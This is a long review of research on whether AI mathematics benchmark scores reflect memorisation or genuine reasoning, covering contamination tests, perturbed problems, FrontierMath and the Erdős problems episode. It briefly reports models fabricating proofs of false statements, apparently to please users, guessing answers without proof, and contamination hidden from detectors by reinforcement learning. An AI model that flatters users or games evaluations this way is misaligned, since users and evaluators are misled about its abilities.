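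Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, had the strongest results. The table shows the share of problems for which each model, given the first 60% of the text, reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier contest than AIME) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

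Some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each question, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which can't have been in its training data. But guessing doesn't explain why Qwen completed half of the MATH-500 problems and none of those in the newest tests. Given only 60% of each question, Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench.

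Memorisation helps explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. Several research groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when training rewarded their answers at random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result on MATH-500. They then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long chains of fractions, squares and cubes, which no model could have memorised. On these problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain.

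They conclude that random rewards merely helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already stored. They argue that the training method tends to strengthen any output to which the model already assigns a high probability, regardless of the reward, and that memorised answers have a high probability. The experiment doesn't fully settle this, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. Random rewards might bring out a habit, such as working through a problem in computer code, that helps more with one than with the other. A good part of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Still, anyone who had measured progress on MATH-500 alone would have concluded that the training taught the model mathematics it had in fact already stored.

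### Contamination that detectors miss

Researchers can test some models for leaked questions without a new contest. Most detection methods rely on a model assigning higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these methods in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* by deliberately contaminating models. They trained the models on half of each benchmark's questions, with solutions from a stronger model, and held out the other half for comparison.

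Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean material raised its average score on six benchmarks by about 11 points. Adding the leaked questions and solutions raised it by almost 9 more, to 47.2%. At this stage the better detectors worked. Given one leaked question and one clean one, the best detector identified the leaked one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Then Wang and colleagues put the contaminated model through a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems. All ten detectors got worse at finding the leak, and kept getting worse as training went on. The model still benefited from the leak, scoring 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same two stages without any leaks. The longest run had 156 steps, far fewer than some advanced reasoning models go through, so a developer who uses reinforcement learning could train a model on a benchmark,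 by accident or on purpose, and leave little trace.

When a finished reasoning model was instead trained on leaked questions with full chains of reasoning, nearly all the detectors did no better than guessing. The model had become more confident on both the leaked questions and similar ones it had never seen. This suggests that a model can learn a reusable method from a leaked solution as well as the answer. A detector that looks for memorised sentences would miss this kind of learning.

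A clean result from a contamination detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen a test. Dates are better evidence, provided that the test's date is compared with the model's release date and not with the training cutoff the company states.

### What remains in 2026

By that standard, memory of the answers cannot explain the best scores of 2026. The USAMO has six problems that require full proofs. On the March 2025 contest, the best model released beforehand scored just under 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of MathArena, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 contest. OpenAI had released the model earlier in the same month as the contest. A panel of language models graded the proofs first, and people then reviewed all of them.

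An older version of one problem could have been online, but each problem is worth only a sixth of the marks, so a leak would have to cover nearly the whole exam to produce such a score. Searches of the 2025 contests found nothing close to that, and most of the problems they did find were easy.

Dates also rule out some of the most impressive results. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and 97% on both the AIME and HMMT that year, but OpenAI released it in April, after all three. It also leads on Apex, twelve problems from 2025 that no model tested in August 2025 could solve. By May 2026 the best score was 80%, but the solutions had been public for months, so nobody can say how much of that is progress.

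The Putnam competition for American undergraduates is a cleaner case. The MathArena team ran the leading systems of the time on the December 2025 problems and submitted their proofs to the official graders, who knew that machines had written them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running inside a program that had it check and revise its proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

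Every step of a proof may appear in a model's training data even when the whole proof cannot. None of the methods described so far can detect this, because standard techniques are expected to be in the training data.

### Changing the problem so that the old method fails

Yudkowsky's test for shallow patterns was to see whether a system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to running this test in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 is drawn from. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible. The original method still works on the first version, though the answer is different, but it fails on the second, which needs a harder method.

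In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and a speaker picks three of them at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give talks in a certain order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must therefore be neighbours, and the one in the middle must speak second. That happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of those 10, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

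| Model | Original problems | Changed, same method works | Changed, same method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath, an older model specialised in mathematics, clearly relied on remembered answers. It lost nearly two thirds of its score when only the details of the problems changed. Before the changes, it solved 32% of the problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from its test set. The two highest-scoring reasoning models lost almost nothing in the first version, so they weren't relying on remembered answers to these problems.

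The drop in the last column is harder to interpret because the new problems are also harder, and most people would do worse on them too. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of o1-mini's errors and estimated that about 40% came from applying a memorised method without checking that it still fitted. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as missed cases. Since o1-mini failed about a fifth of the hard versions, memorised methods would explain failures on roughly one problem in twelve. This estimate rests on very few cases, but it suggests that even in early 2025 the better models usually noticed when a familiar problem had changed. Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a simple program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

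Those models are now well out of date. The closest comparable evidence for 2026 comes from BrokenArXiv, another of MathArena's tests. MathArena takes a result from the abstract of a recent paper, makes it false, for example by reversing an implication, and asks a model to prove it. The model passes if it says the statement is false or admits it has no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the USAMO, passed only 38% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 72%.

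The models can't have been reciting the true theorem, since the papers were too new. They may have been trying to please the user, as *Beyond Benchmarks* describes it, but a habit learned from contests would have the same effect. The statement after "prove that" in an olympiad problem is always true, so a model that has practised on thousands of such problems has had little reason to doubt one. Whichever explanation is right, the ability to write correct olympiad proofs didn't carry over to noticing that a proof was impossible. The improvement from 38% to 72% between two models released weeks apart suggests this weakness is easy to reduce.

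Misleading advice has a smaller effect. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write plausible but wrong hints and added them to otherwise unchanged mathematics problems. The hints lowered the scores of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. A system that only matched surface patterns should have lost more, although nobody has worked out how much.

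### Harder, combined or different

MATH-Perturb alters one problem at a time, so it's hard to tell what a model had practised beforehand. Sun and colleagues had more control over what their model practised in OMEGA, which tested harder, combined and "transformative" problems, because a program generated all the practice and test problems from 40 templates. Their small model was from the Qwen2.5 series, but it couldn't have memorised problems that the program had just generated.

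One of their transformative pairs shows how a small change can make a method useless. In the practice problem, the model must count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. Listing the cases by the number of c's works well. In the test problem, there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters, and the task is to count the words of length n. The list of cases is no longer fixed, but the problem is easy if one counts the words that are not allowed. Three letters can form 3ⁿ words of length n, and the only ones not allowed are the three that use a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

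Training had hardly helped the small model with such changes of method. Sun and colleagues also tested the leading models of early 2025 without extra training. These models' accuracy fell close to zero as the problems grew larger, even though the method stayed the same. Their written reasoning explains part of the drop. They often found the right answer early, kept checking, made a mistake and abandoned the correct answer. On some large problems, they avoided a tedious calculation that they could have done.

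A model that fails on an unfamiliar problem may have had the idea it needed but lost it, or stopped before finishing the work. Such failures should become less common as models get more reliable over long chains of reasoning, as the contest results of 2026 suggest they have. Greater reliability wouldn't be enough for a model that couldn't find a change of method at all.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

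The companies' accounts suggest that reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement from 5% in early 2025 to the 2026 scores. It could have taught models new ways to combine techniques. It could also have made them more likely to find, on the first try, solutions they would otherwise have found only occasionally.

Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For independent attempts this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as it was for AlphaCode's programs. In practice nobody knows p, the chance of success on a single attempt, so one collects n attempts, counts the c correct ones and calculates

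pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one would solve only A.

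Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

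On tests with short answers, a high pass@k may partly reflect luck. An AIME answer is one of a thousand numbers, so a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are much rarer, so luck can't be the whole explanation. But their result depends on how long the models had trained and on what, so it can't show that reinforcement learning never adds anything.

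In the experiment with arithmetic problems, training did seem to add to what the model could already do. Before training, Wu and colleagues recorded the best of 16 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at each problem, scored by how close the result was to the correct number. After training with correct rewards, the model's ordinary attempts scored better than that. It had already been accurate at single steps, and Wu and colleagues think that training taught it to stay accurate through long calculations. However, 16 attempts is few compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed, and Llama didn't beat its own best of 16 after training.

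The most direct evidence on combinations comes from Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, so that the model couldn't know them from its training data. They taught it each function separately, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had never practised and longer chains of functions. Training it to imitate written solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

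This seems to contradict OMEGA, where a model that had learned two skills separately mostly failed to combine them. The results probably differ because the training rewarded different things. Sun and colleagues trained their model on each skill but not on combining them, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded combining them. If so, combining techniques is a separate skill that models can learn, but not just by learning more techniques.

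Olympiad and programming problems give a model a great deal of practice in combining techniques, because nearly all of them require several known techniques at once. A model trained on thousands of these problems may have memorized no answers to a new contest and still have learned from other contests how such techniques usually fit together. The 2026 contests rule out memorized answers, but they can't distinguish this learned skill from a more general search, because either would be enough to succeed.

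Separating these explanations would require testing a model in a field where it knows the basic techniques but has never practised combining them. Yuan and colleagues tried a small version of this. After their model learned to combine string functions, it also got better at combining steps in an unrelated kind of task, where it had practised only the individual steps. Toy functions are very far from research mathematics, but in this case a method of combination did carry over from one kind of problem to another.

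## Does FrontierMath test the novelty that contests lack?

Advanced fields of mathematics have far fewer problems with ready-made solutions than contests do, so models get less practice in them. Success in these fields would therefore be better evidence of a method that doesn't depend on such practice. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred problems from these fields.

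More than 60 mathematicians, including professors, IMO question writers and Fields medallists, helped to create *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Most answers are large numbers or complicated objects, which is meant to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguities and shortcuts.

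Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early research level. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that the tier's 50 problems can take experts weeks. Models can run Python code while they work. According to AI World, Terence Tao predicted that the Tier 3 problems would resist AI for several years.

Problem writers also rated their Tier 1 to 3 problems from 1 to 5 on how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity they required. The creativity rating comes closest to measuring method novelty, though the writers could judge only how new a step seemed to them.

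### A sample problem

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives solutions to several public samples. One concerns a sequence that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues by the rule

aₙ = 198130309625 aₙ₋₁ + 354973292077 aₙ₋₂ − 427761277677 aₙ₋₃ + 370639957 aₙ₋₄.

The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the function n ↦ aₙ extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. In the p-adic system, two whole numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. For p = 5, the numbers 1 and 626 are close because they differ by 5⁴. The extension exists if aₙ and aₘ are as close as one likes whenever n and m are close enough.

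The solution uses an idea from the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, which describes where sequences of this kind equal zero. Each term has the form c₁α₁ⁿ + c₂α₂ⁿ + c₃α₃ⁿ + c₄α₄ⁿ, where the α's are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial whose coefficients come from the rule. In the p-adic system, αⁿ varies continuously with n only if α leaves remainder 1 on division by p, so all four roots must leave remainder 1. "Remainder" here has an extended meaning that also covers roots that aren't whole numbers.

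The rest is arithmetic. The product of the roots is −370,639,957, which must also leave remainder 1 when divided by p, so p divides 370,639,958 = 2 × 13 × 1453 × 9811. The sum of the roots is 198,130,309,625, which must leave remainder 4, so p divides 198,130,309,621 = 37 × 673 × 811 × 9811. Only 9811 appears in both factorizations, and it meets all the conditions.

Most of the difficulty here is background knowledge. A solver needs to know what p-adic numbers are to begin, and one who knows the theorem will probably think of the roots early. The solver then has to factorise two numbers, which a computer does instantly, and has little left to invent.

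A solver could also skip the theory and have a program test the primes in order. Continuity requires that the terms' remainders on division by p repeat with a period that is a power of p. The first candidate, 11, passes this test, because the terms leave the same remainders on division by 11 as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. But 11 is the wrong answer, because the remainders on division by 121 fail the corresponding test. A program that checks both p and p² rejects 11 and stops at 9811. A solver who guesses 9811 from these checks gets full marks without a proof.

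### From 2% to saturation

When FrontierMath launched in 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% in a test that OpenAI ran itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the previous best score as 2.0%.

| Date | System | Problems | Score |
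|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | First version | Under 2% |
| December 2024 | o3, tested by OpenAI | First version | 25.2% |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Tiers 1–3, original | 29% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3, original | 50% |
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Tier 4, original | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4, original | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4, original | 38% |
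| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4, original | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, corrected | 97.6% |

The first and last Tier 4 scores come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. AI World gives 6.3% for the best early model, which differs from QbitAI's first score by less than one problem. The 48% comes from AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*, a secondary source, and was achieved by a system that coordinates AI agents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored 19% on its own.

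In the corrected Tier 4, 41 of the 43 problems are not public, and a score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of those 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

The older scores understate what the models could do, because many of the problems were faulty. At launch, second reviewers had found errors in about 1 in 20 of the problems they sampled. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

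Some of these errors were publicly visible. The first public sample, on Artin's conjecture about prime numbers, included a meaningless formula for four months. A LessWrong user, who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* in early 2025, then reported the error. The problem's author thanked him but replied that models seemed to have understood the intended meaning from context.

Corrections can change a score a lot. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Suppose a system had solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems in the original version, or 48%, and all 23 were sound. Removing seven faulty problems it had missed would raise its score to 23 out of 41, or 56%. If it had also failed the 12 corrected problems only because of their errors, its score would be 35 out of 41, or 85%. The improvement from 48% to 97.6% may therefore be much smaller than it looks. Backlist's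 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that when Epoch rescored a selection of models, their scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

The errors also affect an earlier estimate of how many problems were out of the models' reach. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham pooled 127 runs of various models and found that at least one had solved 57% of the non-public Tier 1 to 3 problems. He guessed that further runs of the same models would reach at most 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, he concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, most of that 20% may have been faulty too.

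### Who had seen the answers?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know. After the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to this, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the statements and solutions. Epoch said that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly, but that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

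According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. When o3 scored 25.2%, Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so nobody could check whether o3 did equally well on such problems.

That comparison is possible with later models. OpenAI has the statements of all the non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and all but 53 of the solutions. For 20 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, it has neither. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports GPT-5.4 Pro's results separately for the two groups.

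| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and the two point in opposite directions. OpenAI lacked only 53 solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, so the ten-point gap there has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the comparison could miss a sizeable advantage from access. Tier 4 is the cleaner test because OpenAI had neither the questions nor the solutions for the withheld problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those problems.

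Two other results make leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the high scores. Google's Deep Think held the record on Tiers 1 to 3 in October 2025, though Google had only the public samples. GPT-6 Astra missed at most one non-public Tier 4 problem, so it must have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

### New problems with known solutions

An unpublished problem may still be solvable by a published method. In FrontierMath's Artin problem, the task is, roughly, to find the share of primes p for which the powers of 2 take longer to return to 1 than the powers of 3, when each power is replaced by its remainder on division by p. Christopher Hooley developed the main method in 1967, and mathematicians already knew that the share is greater than zero. Epoch counts the problem as original because nobody had calculated the number. This is statement novelty, though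 reaching the answer takes a lot of hard work.

Problem authors sometimes don't know how much relevant material is already available. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, an Epoch report commissioned by Google, describes a contributor who believed that a formula his problem relied on was not in the literature. A model found the formula in slides that he had written and forgotten.

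Burnham's pooled runs suggest that web access helps more than repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs, but the last 16 runs added only four problems. Burnham gave it 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, had 16 runs and solved 14 problems that no other system did. Deep Think, which could also search the web, added two more in a single run. Both may have had other advantages, but some problems require adapting obscure results, and a system that can find those results has less to invent.

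The authors' ratings fit this explanation. Across the non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3, Deep Think's success correlated at −0.22 with the background rating and −0.24 with precision, but only −0.09 with creativity. (A correlation of −1 would mean that higher ratings always went with less success, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) Epoch concluded that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because a solver who knows more prior work has less to reinvent. But the creativity ratings may be less reliable than the other two, which would also weaken the correlation. Even the larger correlations account for only about 5% of the variation in success.

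Epoch allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems aren't online and mathematicians look up papers too. It adds that applying known results may make up most human mathematical reasoning. These are good reasons to treat FrontierMath as a measure of useful skill, but a success is weaker evidence for general search if a paper supplies the step that the problem's author expected the solver to discover.

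For a competition at MIT, Epoch AI reduced the models' advantage in knowledge by choosing 23 problems that needed less background or suited the participants' expertise. About 40 people in eight teams had four and a half hours to solve them. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% and OpenAI's o4-mini 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, including every problem that o4-mini solved. So o4-mini's score wasn't only due to its breadth of knowledge, although the time limit probably hurt the humans more.

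### Correct answers without proofs

FrontierMath gives full marks for a correct final answer, however the solver found it. To see how a model approached the problems, Ho, Denain and Glazer asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 complete chains of reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, 13 of which ended in a correct answer (*Beyond benchmark scores*, 2025). OpenAI had run the tests and provided the chains.

The mathematicians agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. In about two thirds of the chains, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. It could often do this even when the problem's author had deliberately disguised the technique, which takes more than matching the problem's wording to a stored solution.

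They also described the model as an informal reasoner that tried low-effort experiments, noticed a pattern and relied on it. In one case it made a correct conjecture and, without trying to prove it, used it to get the right answer. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing". It occurred in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, though more than half involved none.

The failures are more informative about search. One mathematician wrote that the model had a handful of favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them all. Another compared it to a graduate student who has read widely but can't extend the material or apply it in a new way. Only about 18% of the wrong solutions came very close to being right. About three quarters of all the reasoning chains included invented or misremembered details, often in formulas. Ho and colleagues were puzzled that a model with so much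 knowledge didn't make more connections between fields.

One would expect this from a system that recombines stored techniques with limited search, but the study covered one small model from early 2025. Ho and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer.

In the LessWrong post, a former IMO silver medallist from Hungary argued that the format was partly to blame. He had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. He noted that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's test, but in his own trials it did worse on school contest problems requiring proofs than he had at about 14. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed advanced knowledge but few ideas.

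Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, replied that the two results came from very different conditions. OpenAI had given the model far more time to reason, which it used to catch its own errors, while Epoch's test of the public version had produced only 11%. He agreed that secrecy made the scores hard for outsiders to interpret and suggested that future benchmarks could release new problems right after testing models on them. The critic accepted the point about reasoning time but still thought a contest with public problems would be more informative.

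Epoch's main defence against guessing is to require problems whose answers are hard to guess, but contributors applied this requirement unevenly. One of them commented under the same post that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are, and that another contributor hadn't fully taken in the requirement.

### How later models found their answers

Deep Think showed both ways of reaching an answer, retrieval and conjecture, on a public sample problem about "stack-sorting", which *Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath* reprints. Stack-sorting takes a list of different numbers, moves the largest to the end, and then does the same separately to the numbers that were before it and those that were after it. The problem starts with a trillion numbers in random order, and the task is to find how many numbers in the resulting list are, on average, followed directly by a smaller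 one.

A solver can find the formula in a 2020 paper by Colin Defant or derive it. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula but cited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating the average for short lists and extrapolating. The answer, 281,718,171,540, is a trillion times 3 − e (where e is 2.71828…), rounded down, so a solver who recognises the pattern doesn't need to know why e appears. Epoch says this sample is more straightforward than the problems it aims for, which it designs to resist extrapolation.

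Deep Think's Tier 4 successes included one problem that no other developer's model had solved. The problem's author, Jonathan Novak, said the model had followed the approach he had in mind, and that essentially the same argument works for a fairly large class of similar problems. Dan Romik, one of two mathematicians whom Epoch hired to try the model, gave it two new problems of Tier 4 difficulty. It solved the first by applying known techniques, though it did not give a full proof, and failed the second, which he thought required more original thinking. The much older o3-mini had solved the second problem, so one mathematician's sense of what is original does not reliably predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

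Problem 5 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows more clearly what happens when there is little knowledge to draw on. A snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Each time Turbo meets a monster he must start again, though he remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

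The answer is 3. Turbo first walks along the second row until he finds its monster. If the monster isn't in an edge column, he can go around it on either side and step into the square directly below it. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of these two routes is blocked. The rest of the column is safe because its only monster is the one in the second row. If the second-row monster is in an edge column, Turbo needs a staircase-shaped route instead.

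Deep Think failed to solve this problem in ten tries, even though the solution had been public before its training ended. In four of them it gave the correct answer, 3, with completely wrong reasoning, which would have earned full marks on FrontierMath. The same model had just set the record on Tiers 1 to 3, which supports Epoch's view that it had advanced mainly in knowledge and calculation. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a similar study commissioned by xAI, found that xAI's model also relied on background knowledge and preferred long, low-level calculations.

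These studies all describe models from 2025, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score could reflect much better search, a much better command of the literature, or both. Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems on the corrected list, which come from many branches of mathematics, so its method is not specific to one branch. However, its training presumably covered all these branches, and the problem writers already knew how to solve every problem. In *AI in math*, Epoch lists two newer benchmarks, *FrontierMath: Open Problems* and *FrontierMath Erdős*, both made up of problems that mathematicians have not solved.

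## What do "open" problems already solved in the literature show?

Unsolved problems seem like an ideal test, because no solution can have leaked into the training data, but it can be hard to establish that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but all ten already had solutions in print.

The problems came from Paul Erdős, who posed questions throughout his more than 1,500 papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, Erdős Problems, which at the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them "open". According to The Decoder, Bloom has explained that "open" means only that he doesn't know a solution. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke take the label to mean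 roughly that at least one professional has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on one of the problems and recommended it to other students, then found a solution in an old paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

### The announcement and the correction

In October 2025, Sawhney thought Problem 339 on Bloom's site looked too easy to be open. He gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and it named a paper with the solution. He then contacted Sellke, who was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, and they had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open. It found published solutions to ten problems, including 339, and published papers with partial progress on ten others.

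Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at first described this kind of result accurately, joking on 11 October that the model had solved a problem by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Later posts did not mention the earlier solutions. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, said GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems from Bloom's site and made progress on another eleven. Bubeck made a similar claim, which about 100,000 people viewed, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Erdosgate*.

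Bloom quickly called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", because GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted their mistake. Bubeck later said he had been excited about how GPT-5 could help researchers find and connect existing knowledge. He said he had not meant that AI was discovering results on its own, but Marcus did not believe him.

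### What GPT-5 did find

GPT-5's actual achievement was still useful, and a keyword search could not easily have matched it. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed Problem 339 in a 100-page paper, and any of the about 700 later works that cite it might have contained the answer. Searching for Bloom's problem numbers wouldn't have helped either, since he introduced them decades after most of the papers appeared.

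In some cases, the solution was in a paper about something else. Problem 515 concerns integrals involving a certain class of functions. The paper that solves it proves a more general result using different terms and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the paper's reviewer overlooked it. Most of the argument is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained to Sawhney and Sellke.

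For Problem 750, GPT-5 added a small step of its own. The problem asks for a graph, a network of points joined by lines, whose points can't be coloured with any finite number of colours without two joined points matching, but in which any m points include almost m/2 with no lines between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper with a partial result about a different property. In the paper's graphs, you can delete a few of any m points and split the rest into two groups with no lines inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger group is the set Erdős wanted. If 990 of 1,000 points remain, the larger group has at least 495.

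Reading papers from several fields and judging whether their theorems answer a question is search in Yudkowsky's broad sense, and it seems fairly general. But GPT-5 was searching papers that already contained people's proofs, and the deduction it added to Problem 750 was easy, so these successes are little evidence about whether it could have found the proofs itself.

Bloom and Terence Tao soon began reporting failed searches on the site too, when language models couldn't find an existing solution to a problem. A failed search is some evidence that the problem really is open, though a model can miss a paper just as people do.

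### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

Google DeepMind tried to solve the problems as well as look up existing solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent called Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked open. Aletheia is based on Gemini Deep Think and includes a checker for proofs written in ordinary language.

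The checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, narrowed these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers the AI checker passed | 212 |
| Answers people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
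| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Correct answers with no known earlier solution | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers had little value because Aletheia interpreted the question in a way Erdős can't have meant, which often made it trivial. Aletheia didn't have the definitions from Bloom's site, so it often confused two valid meanings of a technical term. In other cases the wording was wrong. Erdős had misstated Problem 75 in one of his papers, and Bloom's site copied the mistake. A proof in Lean wouldn't have exposed such a mistake, since Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement as written.

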